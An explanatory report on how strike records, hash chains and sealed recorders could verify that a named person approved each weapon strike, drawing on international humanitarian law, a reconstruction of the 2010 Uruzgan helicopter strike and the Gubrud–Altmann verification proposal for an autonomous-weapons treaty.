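# Logging and audit trails to verify human approval of individual strikes

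## What a strike record is and what it is for

A strike, or engagement, is one use of a weapon against one target or one specific group of targets. A strike record stores who approved the strike, what they saw on their screens, which commands they gave, and the times of these events. Approval means that a named person authorised that one strike. An audit trail is the ordered series of records that lets a reviewer retrace how the strike came about, sometimes starting from intelligence gathered days before the shot.

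Armed drones have made such records easier to keep. *Verification Is Possible* (Altmann, 2024) reports that around 40 countries owned armed uncrewed aircraft by 2024. A remote operator watches video and other sensor data, judges the scene and decides what to attack. The data and the operator's decisions pass through computers that can store them, and armed forces already routinely record their remote attacks. Several states are also developing autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets after activation without a further human decision. The same aircraft may be able to operate under remote control or autonomously, and an observer on the ground cannot tell which because the difference is in the software.

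A person activates an autonomous weapon before it selects a target. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020) treats it as a core problem that this person does not know the specific target, or exactly when and where the weapon will apply force. A log of the activation is therefore not a record that someone approved an individual strike.

### An invented engagement

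Suppose an operator flies a small armed drone along a treeline from a control station 30 kilometres away, and a commander in another room watches the same video. Recognition software draws a box round a man and labels him "armed person", with a confidence score of 0.87. At 14:06:12 the operator asks for permission to attack, and at 14:06:31 the commander gives it. At 14:06:44 the man lays his rifle on the ground and raises both hands. The operator releases the weapon at 14:06:52, and it hits eleven seconds later.

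| Field | What it would hold in this case |
|---|---|
| Operator | A code for the person at the controls |
| Commander | A code for the person who gave permission |
| Sensor data as displayed | The video on both screens, with the sharpness and delay it had there |
| Machine recommendations | The box, the label, the score of 0.87 and any later change to them |
| Commands | The request, the permission and the release command |
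| Times | A clock reading for each item, from clocks that agree with one another |
| Weapon release | A signal from the drone that the munition left at 14:06:52 |
| Impact | Position, video of the hit at 14:07:03 and the scene afterwards |

The words "as displayed" matter because a drone's camera may store sharper video than the radio link can carry. A reviewer who watches the sharper file could blame the operator for missing a detail that never appeared on the operator's screen.

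Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, proposed a similar list and added a camera view of the operator's hands on the controls. Their primary record covers a short period up to and including the selection of the target and the command to attack. That suits their purpose of checking whether a human gave the order, but it is too short for some others. In the invented case, the record would probably show the raised hands, but it could miss an hour of earlier surveillance that made someone suspect the man, and it would end before the impact.

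A strike may also have more than one approver. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) describes how NATO doctrine divides the decision. For planned attacks, a joint force commander approves a list of targets in advance. When a target turns up during an operation, a commander with the necessary authority approves the attack on that specific person or object. In immediate combat, those who fire make the whole choice. A record with room for only one name would leave out whoever put the target on the list.

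### The rules a record bears on

Most of the relevant law is in *Additional Protocol I of 1977*, a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions and is published by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). Article 48 sets out the principle of distinction, which requires the parties to a conflict to distinguish civilians from combatants at all times and to direct their operations only against military objectives. Under Article 50, an attacker who doubts whether a person is a civilian must treat that person as one. The software's score of 0.87 does not show whether doubt remained, since such a score need not be a probability, so a reviewer would have to know what other information the commander had.

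Under Article 57, on precautions, the people planning an attack or ordering it must do "everything feasible" to check that the target is lawful. They must not launch an attack if they can expect it to cause civilian harm that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. The article also requires an attack to be cancelled or suspended once it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective or has special protection.

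Article 41 protects people who are hors de combat, or out of the fight. This includes anyone who is in the enemy's power, clearly expresses an intention to surrender, or is unable to fight back because of wounds or sickness, as long as that person commits no hostile act and does not try to escape. The protection applies when the attacker recognises, or in the circumstances should recognise, that the person is in that condition. In the invented case, eight seconds passed between the raised hands and the release. Whether the operator should have recognised a surrender depends on what the screen showed in those eight seconds and on the delay in the link. The attack at 14:06:52 may have been unlawful even if the commander's approval at 14:06:31 was lawful.

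Sari breaks the duty to verify a target into four elements: gathering information, assessing its reliability, judging the target's legal status, and determining which specific person or object the attack will hit. A strike record captures the gathered information fairly well, and the aim point shows which person or object the crew chose. People assess reliability and legal status mostly in their heads, so the record includes those assessments only if someone says or writes down the reasons.

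How long the duty to verify lasts for an autonomous weapon is also disputed. The ICRC, on Sari's account, suggests that the operator must complete the verification before launch, in which case all the evidence of it should exist by then. Sari answers that the duty concerns the actual person or object attacked, so it cannot end before someone or something has identified that target. If Sari is right, recording has to continue until the weapon has selected one target.

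States also have a duty to investigate, which the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2022) describes in two parts. They must search for those responsible for grave breaches, which are violations serious enough to count as war crimes, and bring them before a court. They must also suppress lesser violations, by discipline or other means. The treaties do not prescribe how to investigate or what standard of evidence to apply, and states rarely publish their own procedures. The Geneva Academy of International Humanitarian Law and Human Rights began work on this gap in 2014, and the ICRC joined it in 2017. Their 16 guidelines, published in 2019 and summarised on the ICRC's page *Guidelines on investigating violations of IHL*, begin with recording information and identifying incidents that need an investigation, then cover the structure and procedure of investigating bodies.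 The guidelines do not have the force of a treaty. None of the articles above expressly requires an armed force to store a record of each approval, though US bills of 2026 would create duties of that kind.

### Legal review, investigation and outside verification

Legal review starts before a weapon reaches the field. Article 36 of the Protocol obliges a state to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon in some or all circumstances. No strikes have happened yet, so reviewers would need trial records of what the display shows, how much time an operator has, how often the recognition software errs and whether anyone notices. Their findings can pass into the weapon's manual. According to SIPRI, use outside the circumstances that the review authorised can later help to prove what the user knew or intended. To establish whether a strike was within those circumstances,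 its record needs names, times and the weapon's settings, including the software version, the area of operation and the type of target it was set to find.

Lawyers examining a strike afterwards want to know what the approver was thinking, and the legal tests differ. Under Additional Protocol I, an unlawful attack is a war crime if the attacker acts wilfully, which the ICRC's commentary takes to include recklessness but not ordinary negligence. The Rome Statute, the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court, requires "intent and knowledge", which many scholars take to exclude recklessness. If a recording proved that the operator noticed the man's arms go up, thought he might be surrendering, and fired anyway, it could support a conviction under the Protocol's test but might not be enough under the Statute's. According to SIPRI, failing to take precautions is not in itself a war crime,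 but a court could treat it as part of the evidence that a commander meant to hit civilians.

An investigation of one strike usually starts with a harmful incident and no suspect, so investigators must be able to find the record from a place and a time alone. They need different things from it depending on the type of inquiry. Some militaries assess the result of every use of force, and the impact video matters most for that. A safety investigation follows a technical mishap and depends on the machine's logs. Administrative inquiries are meant to find the facts and any faults in the system that no court would punish, so records of many similar strikes are useful. A criminal case requires identities, commands and proof of who has had custody of the files. All investigators need the material itself, in readable form, and the chance to interview the people whose codes appear in it.

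Outsiders, such as another state or an international body under a treaty, need less of the record's content, since they may want to establish only that a human decided, but they have less reason to trust whoever kept it. Altmann argues that inspecting the weapon's software cannot settle this, because armed forces would consider it far too intrusive and the owner could load a different version soon after the inspectors left. The alternative is to check stored data after the attack. Gubrud and Altmann's version of this uses an inspectable device called a glass box. Outsiders then need early proof that the data are original, but they can wait months to see the data, until it no longer matters to the fighting.

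If a state hands over nothing, analysts may still recover evidence from a downed drone. Kallenborn (2025), in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, lists flight logs, altitude data, images and video among the things they may find. A drone that has no means of receiving remote commands very probably acted autonomously. However, encryption or a self-destruct function can defeat this analysis, and a working radio receiver proves only that someone could have given an order.

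### Hashes, signatures, time stamps and chains

A hash is a short code that a computer derives from data by a published procedure. If one bit of a video file changes, the code changes too, and nobody can rebuild the video from the code. The widely used SHA-256 produces 64 characters whether the input is a single word or an hour of film. Anyone who has kept the original code can hash the file again later and compare the two codes. A stranger can work out a very short entry from its code, however. If the entry can only be "approved" or "refused", they can hash both words and see which code matches, so designers add a long random number to the data before hashing it.

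A digital signature helps identify who made a hash, which the hash alone cannot do. The signer's device uses a secret key and the hash of a message to produce another code. Anyone can then use the matching public key, which can be shared freely, to confirm that the secret key signed that message. This links the message to a key, but a colleague might have borrowed the key. Gubrud and Altmann propose that the weapon work only with physical keys, which would hold identity codes and which the operator and the commander must control at all times. They concede that it is still difficult to prove who gave a command.

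Times need separate protection because the owner of a clock can set it back. To get a trusted time stamp, the owner sends the hash to an independent service, which adds the time from its own clock, signs the two together and returns them. The stamp proves that the data existed by that time. If the commander's approval was stamped before 14:06:52, it came before the release, but if it was stamped that evening, someone could have written it after the release.

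In a hash chain every entry includes the code of the entry before it. Here are three entries from the invented strike, with made-up codes of four characters:

| Entry | Text | Code carried over | Own code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14:06:31 commander approves | none | 7c1e |
| 2 | 14:06:44 man raises hands | 7c1e | b20d |
| 3 | 14:06:52 weapon released | b20d | 4f93 |

If someone changes the time in entry 2 to 14:06:54, so that the man seems to surrender after the release, entry 2 yields a different code, say e6a8. Entry 3 still contains b20d, and the mismatch exposes the change. A careful forger would also put e6a8 into entry 3 and recompute that entry's code, which becomes d517. The chain is then consistent again, and only someone who received the original code, 4f93, before the forgery can detect the change. The protection therefore depends on quickly sending the latest code somewhere the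 owner cannot alter it.

Hashing a strike record makes it tamper-evident, meaning that later changes can be detected, but does not prevent anyone from altering or deleting it. Making the record tamper-resistant, or difficult to alter or delete, requires sealed hardware, write-once memory, or copies held by separate parties.

### Four questions about any record

Hashes and hash chains can show very reliably whether the record has been altered, provided that the hashes were out of the owner's control before anyone had a motive to change the data.

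A strike log is complete if it has a record of every engagement that took place. An unbroken chain of records for forty strikes doesn't show whether a crew carried out a forty-first with the recorder off. To find an unrecorded strike, a reviewer has to check the log against other sources, such as munitions stocks, flight hours, damage on the ground or witness accounts.

A strike record can be false even if a hash shows that nobody has altered it. The clock may have been wrong from the start, the software may have labelled a farmer with a hoe an "armed person", or someone may have fed the recorder old video. Signatures and time stamps do little to reveal these problems, so the reviewer has to compare the record with the impact site, data from other sensors and the accounts of people who were there.

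The last question is whether a strike record shows that the commander made a judgment or only that the commander acted. Sari discusses an objection, raised in the UN talks on autonomous weapons, that a system could fall outside the definition of an autonomous weapon merely because a person rubber-stamps the targets a machine proposes. Gubrud and Altmann set a stricter standard, which requires the commander to hold fire without enough information to tell combatants from civilians independently of the machine's assessment. A record of the display can establish that the commander had this information available. It is harder to infer whether the commander used it, though the questions asked over the radio and the number of earlier refusals would help. In the invented case, the commander approved the strike 19 seconds after the request. The logged command would be the same whether the commander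 had watched the man for an hour, in which case 19 seconds may be ample, or had just sat down, in which case it may be far too little.

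## Uruzgan, 2010: a strike reconstructed from its recordings

On 21 February 2010, two US Army helicopters destroyed three vehicles on a mountain road in southern Afghanistan, near the edge of Uruzgan province. Everyone in them was a civilian. The captain who approved the strike could not see the vehicles and had no video screen, so he depended on reports from a crew at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada, who were flying a Predator, an armed surveillance drone. Much of the conversation that led to his decision survives in written documents. *The Compliance Trap and the Protection of Civilians* (Holder, 2021) describes them as the only public record of a drone crew at work during a live operation.

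One part of the record is a transcript of the crew's intercom and radio. The rest is the roughly 2,000-page file of an Army investigation led by Major General Timothy McHale, which includes 57 interviews. McHale's team built a 66-foot timeline around the walls of a hangar, according to *Under Afghan Skies (1)*, the first part of a long essay based on the file by the geographer Derek Gregory, published on Geographical Imaginations.

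### From the camera to the captain

The drone's video went to the crew in Nevada, to image analysts at Hurlburt Field in Florida, and to special forces headquarters at Kandahar and Bagram in Afghanistan. In Florida, according to HuffPost's extract from Andrew Cockburn's book *Kill Chain*, one analyst watched the screen while another typed conclusions, which a more senior colleague sent to Nevada by text chat. The crew's intelligence coordinator read the messages aloud. The pilot then radioed an air controller on the ground, who was with the captain and relayed the information to him.

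The Florida analysts had no line to the controller. According to Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (2)* (2020), the captain's team had chosen not to bring a portable video receiver so, unknown to the drone crew, neither the captain nor the controller could watch the video or read the chat.

The team had landed near the village of Khod at about 03:00, with Afghan soldiers and police, to look for a bomb factory. Radio intercepts soon suggested that the Taliban were gathering to attack. Shortly before 05:00 a gunship found vehicles five or six kilometres away, moving south towards the village. Most of the passengers were Hazaras, an ethnic group the Taliban had persecuted, travelling together for safety. At 05:12, three minutes after the drone's pilot first reported seeing one of the vehicles, the controller radioed that the team needed to destroy all the vehicles and everyone with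 them. The captain held off because the vehicles were still distant and nobody had clearly identified weapons.

Over the next three hours, the analysts' reports changed on their way to him. The times and wording here come from Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (3)*.

| Local time | What the Florida analysts reported | What the pilot radioed to the controller |
|---|---|---|
| 05:36 to 05:38 | At least one child near an SUV, then two children | "Two possible children", and a possible rifle in the pickup |
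| 05:40 to 05:41 | A man helped a child into the back of the SUV | Potential use of human shields, after the crew thought it saw a scuffle in the pickup |
| 07:10 | The vehicles seem to be leaving, and are too far away to be outflanking the US force | Nothing about this assessment |
| After 07:30 | 21 men of military age, no women, two possible children; later, only one adolescent | The same figures, then "early teens", then one adolescent |

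The pilot reported the children promptly in the first exchange, but he called them "possible" children. An intelligence NCO later read the analysts' messages to the investigators from a printout, and the messages did not contain the word "possible". The crew had already rejected the sighting on the intercom. The sensor operator, who controlled the camera, doubted that children would be out at that hour, and the pilot complained that the analysts were quicker to report children than rifles.

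When the subject came up again after 07:30, the controller asked whether "children" meant teenagers or toddlers. The sensor operator suggested an age of about 12 without consulting the analysts in Florida, and the pilot radioed "early teens". The analysts confirmed this, then reduced the count to one adolescent. The controller replied that a 12- or 13-year-old with a weapon was just as dangerous.

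Two fighter jets flew over at about 06:50, and the vehicles then turned west, away from the village. The controller thought they were either going round to attack from the side or trying to avoid a fight. At 07:10 the chief analyst in Florida wrote that they were avoiding a fight, since they had driven past every road that would have brought them back. The intelligence coordinator answered that it was too soon to tell. The pilot never passed on the analyst's view, and at 07:19 he told the controller that the road was trending south again. He later told investigators that he preferred the safest call for the soldiers on the ground.

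### The decision and the deaths

At Kandahar, the senior officers had slept through most of this. Soon after 08:00 a military lawyer, Captain Brad Cowan, read the chat printouts and watched the drone's video. He advised that there were not enough grounds for a strike because he saw no hostile act or intent and the vehicles were moving away. He also reasoned that anyone who looked like a child in such poor video must be fairly young. The staff had measured the distance to Khod as 12.8 kilometres. They agreed to send other helicopters to stop the vehicles and search them.

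The captain at Khod did not know about this plan. Headquarters had to send a chat message to Nevada to reach him, asking the pilot to radio the controller so that the captain would switch on his satellite phone. Meanwhile, new intercepts and reports of women and children leaving nearby villages had convinced him that the Taliban were surrounding his force and that the vehicles would complete the encirclement. He decided that the helicopters should attack while the vehicles were in open country.

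The helicopter crews were misinformed too. The captain had asked for aircraft as a precaution, under an informal label that special forces used when they expected a fight, but the request reached the crews as a call from troops already under fire. They heard that at least three weapons and 21 men of military age had been positively identified, but nothing about adolescents or children, according to Cockburn's book, as quoted in Dead Wild Roses' *Murder, by the numbers* (2015).

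The helicopters fired at 08:46. *Afghan survivors describe NATO helicopter assault* (Nissenbaum and Bakhshi, 2010) reports survivors' accounts that the helicopters came from behind and that they did not know they were in danger until the first vehicle exploded. Women then jumped out of the second vehicle and waved. According to *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (Los Angeles Times, 2010), the crew stopped firing when they saw brightly coloured clothing. The article also indicates that the Predator did not fire. Within six minutes someone watching the drone's video reported women in the wreckage, and within 25 minutes someone identified children.

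Counts of the dead differ, despite hours of video from directly overhead. U.S. Forces Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010) reports up to 23 killed and 12 injured. Holder reports that village elders identified 23 dead, while the military's inquiries identified only 15 or 16. According to Stars and Stripes, the Afghan cabinet counted 27, including four women and a child, while the US finding was 23 men. The Army paid compensation for 23 deaths.

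### What the recordings established

McHale concluded that the drone crew had ignored or downplayed information that the vehicles were not an attacking force. That finding depended on comparing three records. The chat showed what the analysts in Florida had reported, the intercom how the crew reacted, and the radio what the pilot passed on. One investigator counted 13 passages in which the crew had modified the analysts' assessments and 19 that suggested the crew wanted to confirm the vehicles as a good target.

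The crew's commanding officer objected that the grumbling stayed on the intercom and never affected what the pilot said on the radio. The added "possible" and the missing message of 07:10 are evidence against this. The commanding officer also argued that the controller had been leaning towards a strike from the start, and the radio call of 05:12 supports this. Gregory finds merit in both positions, because the crew adopted an account that others had begun and then strengthened it.

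The recordings also showed where people's memories were wrong. The pilot told the investigators of about 200 sightings of long cylindrical objects, then put the number of weapons at about 30, and finally conceded that the analysts had made only one or two definite reports of a weapon. McHale's report gives three positive identifications in more than three and a half hours, possibly of the same weapon. In any case, people in Afghanistan commonly owned AK-47s.

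Colonel Gus Benton, who commanded the special forces headquarters at Bagram, had telephoned Kandahar at 08:20 to press for a strike. He told the investigators that the vehicles had been getting closer to Khod. The investigators pointed to the direction marker on the drone video, which showed the vehicles heading south-west, and to a map of the route. They measured the vehicles at about 5.5 kilometres from the village at the start and about 15 kilometres when the helicopters hit them. Holder gives 21 kilometres, which may reflect a different way of measuring.

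### What they left open

The approval is among the worst-documented events of the morning. The captain said that between 08:20 and 08:30 he told Kandahar he was about to clear the helicopters to attack. The day officer there insisted that headquarters would have stopped him if he had told them. Transcripts of the captain's reports should have settled this, but those available to McHale's team stopped at 06:50 and did not resume before the strike, and nobody explained why. A dependable log of approvals, with times and recipients, would have shown which man was right.

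There is no recording of what the controller and the captain said to each other, since the transcript covers only the crew's intercom and the radio traffic the crew could hear. The controller said he told the captain exactly what the aircraft reported. They disagreed about one of the captain's reasons. According to the controller, the captain still believed a senior Taliban figure was in the vehicles, which would have required approval from a higher level. The captain said he had dropped that idea.

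This uneven coverage affects who gets the blame. Most critics have relied on the transcript, which preserves the drone crew's private remarks, and Gregory argues that they have therefore concentrated on the crew. No equivalent record exists of the conversation between the controller and the captain, or of much of what officers said at Kandahar and Bagram. McHale's interviews partly fill the gap, but by then the witnesses knew that civilians had died.

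Even the video was a partial record. The sensor operator usually kept the camera on the front pickup, whose passengers were all male, while the women and children were in the other two vehicles. The picture also lost quality in transmission, so a copy saved in Nevada would be sharper than what the Florida analysts saw when they reported a child.

At 05:39 the intelligence coordinator relayed a request to remove data such as coordinates from the image if a clearly hostile child appeared, so that someone could capture a still. Gregory presumes this was a precaution about evidence. The released file contains no sign that McHale's team looked into the request, although a still without coordinates would be harder to match to the rest of the record.

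### Why a record of the approval would have missed the main error

If the Army had kept only a sealed record of the approval, it would have contained the captain's name, a time shortly before 08:46 and a statement that he acted against an imminent threat to his force. All of this could have been accurate. The captain had the authority to approve the strike. The US rules of engagement allowed force against "hostile intent" before any attack had begun, and they did not require an imminent threat to be immediate. McHale's investigation found no evidence that the strike broke those rules or the law of armed conflict.

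The entry for what the approver saw would have been blank. A careful reviewer might have taken that as a warning, but it would not have shown that analysts had reported children three hours earlier, or that they thought the vehicles were leaving. A record of every word spoken to the captain would have let a reviewer see the description change from "possible children" to "early teens", but it would not have included the 07:10 message, which never reached him. To find such an omission, a reviewer needs the messages the pilot's station received as well as those it sent.

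It's harder to say whether better information would have prevented the strike. The captain heard about possible children, but the controller's remark about armed 12-year-olds suggests that the two men were ready to discount such reports. The intercepts also made an attack seem more likely to them. Captain Cowan's response points the other way. He had the chat printouts and the video, and advised against a strike within about half an hour. But he was in a headquarters that nobody was attacking, and he later told the investigators that the vehicles had met the definition of an imminent threat at all times.

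In Holder's reading of the transcript, the deeper problem is that the people involved had settled on a strike and were looking for facts that would make it permissible: weapons, men of military age, and "tactical" movement. They never took seriously the possibility that the passengers were ordinary travellers, though they do not seem to have deliberately misdescribed people they knew to be civilians. When the passengers stopped to pray at dawn, the crew treated it as a sign that they were Taliban.

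Holder acknowledges that one case cannot show how common this is. Holder also supports the argument by saying that the transcript contains no reference to international humanitarian law, but Gregory quotes the sensor operator as mentioning "proportionality and distinction", two of that law's central principles. The broader argument still matters for the design of records, because if approvers must fill in a form stating the grounds for an attack, people under pressure may start collecting phrases that fit the form. The raw messages are a check on that because they also preserve the doubts that nobody copied into the official reasons.

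### Findings, discipline and release

The command posts took about 12 hours to report civilian casualties, although the drone's video showed women and children at the scene within half an hour. According to Stars and Stripes, a surgeon treating the survivors finally sent the news up the chain of command. General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded US and NATO forces in Afghanistan, ordered the investigation within hours of hearing. States have a duty to investigate possible violations, but this inquiry began only after someone had raised the alarm.

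McHale submitted the report on 18 April 2010, and McChrystal approved its findings on 21 May. Besides the drone crew, the report blamed the command posts, which had failed to give the captain evidence and analysis that the vehicles were not a threat. It praised the captain for waiting patiently for several hours, but found that he did not clearly understand who was in the vehicles or where they were going.

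McChrystal reprimanded four officers, including senior leaders at battalion and brigade level, and admonished two junior ones. These were administrative measures, although the Los Angeles Times noted that a letter of reprimand usually ends an officer's career. McHale could not recommend discipline for the drone crew because it belonged to the Air Force, so McChrystal asked the Air Force to investigate. Its chief of staff, General Norton Schwartz, acknowledged mistakes and wanted action on the findings, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Evaluating Uruzgan Incident*.

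Several of the changes concerned language. McChrystal ordered training with standard terms and case studies, and directed the units involved to retrain on reporting civilian casualties. He also accepted McHale's recommendation to stop using "military-age male", which had come to imply that any adult man was a fighter. Later Army guidance warned that words such as "flanking" can lead people to assume hostile intent without good reason. These changes may have had limited effect, since the journalist Nick Turse found "military-age male" still in use in 2013.

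The record became public in stages. The military released a redacted summary on 29 May 2010. The Los Angeles Times obtained the transcript through a freedom of information request, and Cloud, Moore and Welsh (2011) published it in *Transcripts of U.S. drone attack* on 8 April 2011. The Pentagon at first refused to release the investigation file to the American Civil Liberties Union, but did so on 20 May 2011 after a court challenge.

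At least 400 pages were still withheld. The public file has no full chat log and no interview with the sensor operator, and its only images from the drone's video are two stills of the missile strike and its aftermath. Outsiders can trace how the word "children" changed but cannot judge from the footage whether a child was visible. Similar secrecy recurs with later strike videos.

### Failed links and lost footage

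At Uruzgan the drone's video link worked well enough for people on two continents to follow the vehicles. In October 2015 a US gunship hit a hospital in the Afghan city of Kunduz, reportedly after its data link had failed. When a link fails, headquarters cannot see what the crew sees or send a correction, and any record kept at headquarters will have a gap. The aircraft therefore needs its own recorder, and the log should show when the link went down so that a reviewer can tell a technical fault from a deleted file.

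The Dutch air strike on Hawija, Iraq, raises the question of how long anyone must keep the data. The strike hit a building used for improvised bombs on 2 or 3 June 2015. Nearly five years later, Ben Meindertsma was still in litigation with the US Defense Department over its reports on the attack and investigation of the casualties, according to a letter from U.S. Central Command (2020). Footage that officials had described as lost reportedly turned up in 2025.

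If so, anyone who examined the strike in the intervening decade did not have the footage. To prevent this, a rule requiring recordings would also have to set a minimum retention period long enough for slow inquiries and lawsuits. It would also have to require a list of all copies and their locations, so that an inquiry could check a claim that footage no longer exists. A hash stored with an outside body in 2015 would also have let investigators authenticate the recovered file.

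## The Gubrud–Altmann proposal: sealing the record of every attack

In May 2013, two years before the Hawija strike, Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann described how an outside body could hold the hashes of strike records while the armed force kept the records themselves. Gubrud was then at Princeton University's Program on Science and Global Security, and Altmann was a physicist at TU Dortmund. They designed the scheme for a treaty that would ban autonomous weapons but allow remotely operated ones, with an international treaty organisation to check that states complied. Altmann restated the scheme in 2024 with some additions.

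### Checking the attack instead of the weapon

Gubrud and Altmann start from the premise that inspecting a drone's software cannot prove that the drone has no autonomous mode. Gubrud (2014), in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, adds that even well-documented software is hard to interpret, and that an owner might deliberately obscure it. Delegates at the UN talks in Geneva had begun to ask whether anyone could verify a ban. Gubrud's answer was a treaty that would prohibit autonomous weapons and also require a human decision for every use of force. Inspectors would look for evidence of that decision after the attack instead of trying to prove that the drone had no autonomous mode.

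Mittelsteadt (2021), in *AI Verification*, thinks that inspectors could do more before an attack, and that other experts have wrongly assumed inspectors must see all of a weapon's software or none of it. Inspectors could examine only the subsystem that releases the weapon and trace where its instructions come from. The owner could keep the rest of the software closed, including the operating system, and inspectors would assume that AI might be running there. If a release command could come from a closed part, the weapon would fail the inspection. Hashes of the approved code would later help inspectors notice if someone had replaced it.

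This would make inspection less intrusive, but a human command has to travel from a console, through a radio, to the release mechanism. If it passes through a component that inspectors cannot examine, they cannot tell whether the command came from a person or began inside that component. The weapon would probably need a separate command path, designed from the start for outsiders to inspect. Mittelsteadt presents the idea as a starting point for engineers and accepts that a determined state could deceive any such mechanism. The idea could still support the Gubrud–Altmann scheme, because an inspector who understands the release subsystem can judge whether a recorder attached to it will register every shot.

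### From the console to the archive

The owner first registers each remotely operated weapon with the treaty organisation. Technicians then fit small recording devices called glass boxes, one to the control console and one to the weapon. Their hardware and software are public, so that any state can check what they do. The glass boxes hold only hashes and times. The full data go into what Altmann calls black boxes, which stay with the armed force.

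The operator and the commander then unlock the weapon with the physical keys that identify them. Gubrud and Altmann also suggest that if the screen shows several possible targets, the operator should have to take one unmistakable action to select a target and another to start the attack. The system might also ask for confirmation. They would consider banning brain-computer interfaces, because it is unclear what would count as a decision if the operator only had to think it.

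During the attack, the console's black box stores the primary record, including the view of the operator's hands. The weapon's black box stores the weapon's own events, such as a missile launch. The glass box on the weapon also has to detect the shot, either with its own sensor or from a signal supplied by the weapon. Its own sensor would be safer, because software that fired without permission could also suppress the signal.

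The console then computes a hash of its record, and the glass box stores it with the time of the attack command. This pair is the use-of-force identifier. The console immediately sends it over the radio link to the weapon, whose glass box stores it beside the time of the shot and a hash of the weapon's own data. For the invented strike on the man at the treeline, with some made-up fractions of a second, the two boxes might hold this:

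| Time | Event | Glass box that stores the time |
|---|---|---|
| 14:06:52.0 | The operator gives the release command | Console |
| 14:06:52.4 | The munition leaves the drone | Drone |
| 14:06:54.0 | The use-of-force identifier reaches the drone | Drone |

The command's recorded time must be earlier than the shot's, or the command could not have caused the shot. The identifier in the drone's glass box shows that this drone was in contact with this console at about the time of the attack. However, the console can compute the hash only once the record is finished, so the identifier may reach the drone after it has fired. Neither version of the proposal stops a drone from firing without an identifier. The scheme is meant to expose a missing approval later, and to deter states that expect exposure.

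Inspectors from the treaty organisation visit periodically to check that the glass boxes work and copy their contents. In Altmann's 2024 version, a state could also gather the hashes on a national server. The organisation would download them from there more often, so they would leave the state's control sooner. Gubrud and Altmann say that a thief who stole the organisation's archive would get nothing but "strings of gibberish". That is true of the hashes, but the time stamps would show when and how often each console was used to attack, which could help an enemy during a war.

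Months later, but probably not much more than a year after the attacks, the organisation asks for the original data on some of them. It may choose them at random or because someone has challenged them. It then checks the data against the stored hashes. The 2013 version relied on challenges, and in 2014 Gubrud suggested a quota of random checks.

Gubrud and Altmann say that a state could reveal only selected details of an attack, but they do not set out a method. If the console hashes the whole file at once, inspectors need the whole unedited file to check it. With a Merkle tree, the console would instead cut the record into pieces, hash each piece into a code, and then hash the codes together in pairs until one code remained. The state could later hand over one piece with a few of the intermediate codes, and inspectors could check the piece by recomputing the final code.

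Many small drones explode on their targets, destroying any data stored on board. For these, Altmann proposes that the weapon send its data to the control station just before it hits, and that the station compute and store both hashes. This preserves the data but removes an independent check, since the station now produces both hashes. If the radio link fails during the final dive, the last seconds of data are lost.

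### How much data, and how many checks

If we assume that a record covers 90 seconds and that its video and other data come to 5 megabits a second, the record takes up about 56 megabytes. Its SHA-256 hash takes up 32 bytes. A state that carried out 10,000 such attacks would have to keep about 560 gigabytes, which fits on one ordinary disk. The treaty organisation would hold 320 kilobytes of hashes from the consoles, the same amount from the weapons, and the time stamps.

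Storage is therefore not a serious obstacle. Altmann expects the extra cost to be negligible compared with the cost of developing and maintaining the weapons. This is more plausible for a large drone than for a cheap one, since a sealed recorder could noticeably raise the price of a cheap drone. His comparison also leaves out inspectors' salaries.

Random checks work well if violations are fairly common. Suppose that 5% of the recorded attacks lacked human control and the organisation checks 60 attacks. Each check has a 95% chance of picking an attack that had human control, so the chance that all 60 did is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%. The organisation therefore has about a 95% chance of finding at least one violation. The total number of attacks hardly matters if it is much larger than 60. The 60 records would come to about 3.4 gigabytes and 90 minutes of recording.

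| Recorded attacks without human control | Records checked | Chance that a check recognises a violation | Chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60 | 100% | 95% |
| 5% | 60 | 50% | 78% |
| 1% | 60 | 100% | 45% |
| 1% | 299 | 100% | 95% |
| 0.1% | 60 | 100% | 6% |

The 95% figure assumes that every attack has a record and that inspectors recognise every violation in the records they check. The organisation must also choose which records to check after the hashes have left the owner's control, and must count a "lost" file as a failed check, because a state could otherwise hide embarrassing files by claiming to have lost them.

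When violations are rare, inspectors need a reason to pick one attack over another. Altmann suggests looking for weapons that react faster than a person could, and for swarms that split into more groups than the available operators could control. Witnesses and online material might supply other leads. Kallenborn lists similar signs but notes that drones programmed to follow fixed GPS routes can also attack in large numbers with few operators. A suspicious swarm is therefore grounds for requesting the record of the attack, which may show that the state committed no violation.

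### Ways to defeat the scheme

A state could keep a second, unregistered fleet. Gubrud and Altmann reply that the most powerful autonomous weapons would need extensive development and testing, which is difficult to conceal. Gubrud expects national intelligence services to notice any programme large enough to threaten other states strategically. Altmann also proposes that states exchange information about their weapon types, admit observers to manoeuvres and open their bases to inspection.

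These answers are stronger for jet-powered combat aircraft than for small drones. As Kallenborn points out, a simple autonomous weapon takes only basic programming skills, and Ukraine and Russia have each built more than a million drones. Inspectors could hardly check a million glass boxes. The delay in disclosure is also a weakness. Mittelsteadt cites a test from Paul Nitze, a former US deputy secretary of defense, under which verification should reveal a militarily significant violation early enough for the other side to respond and deny the violator its advantage. Records that inspectors open a year later cannot do that in a short war. Intelligence services would have to detect violations that quickly, while the records would mainly help deter violations and settle accusations.

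A state could also cheat at a registered console. Software could issue the release command in the operator's place, or the operator could press a button whenever a lamp lights up. The hash would match in both cases because the console computes it from whatever the recorder received. The camera on the operator's hands is a partial defence because inspectors can compare its footage with the logged command. Hashing the record promptly also helps, since a forger would have only seconds to produce a matching video. But a state that prepared in advance could seat an actor at the console. *A-Tag* (2026), a design for binding a digital file to a check that a live human was present, would make it harder for software to act alone, but it would not stop an operator from pressing the button whenever the lamp lights up.

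A-Tag also doesn't identify the person, and a physical key doesn't either if a commander has lent it to a deputy. According to *I-HITL* (2026), which examines devices for approving the actions of AI agents, only a biometric check at every approval would prevent someone from handing the device over. A borrowed key might matter little to the treaty organisation, since a human still made the decision, but in a criminal inquiry it could put the wrong person under suspicion.

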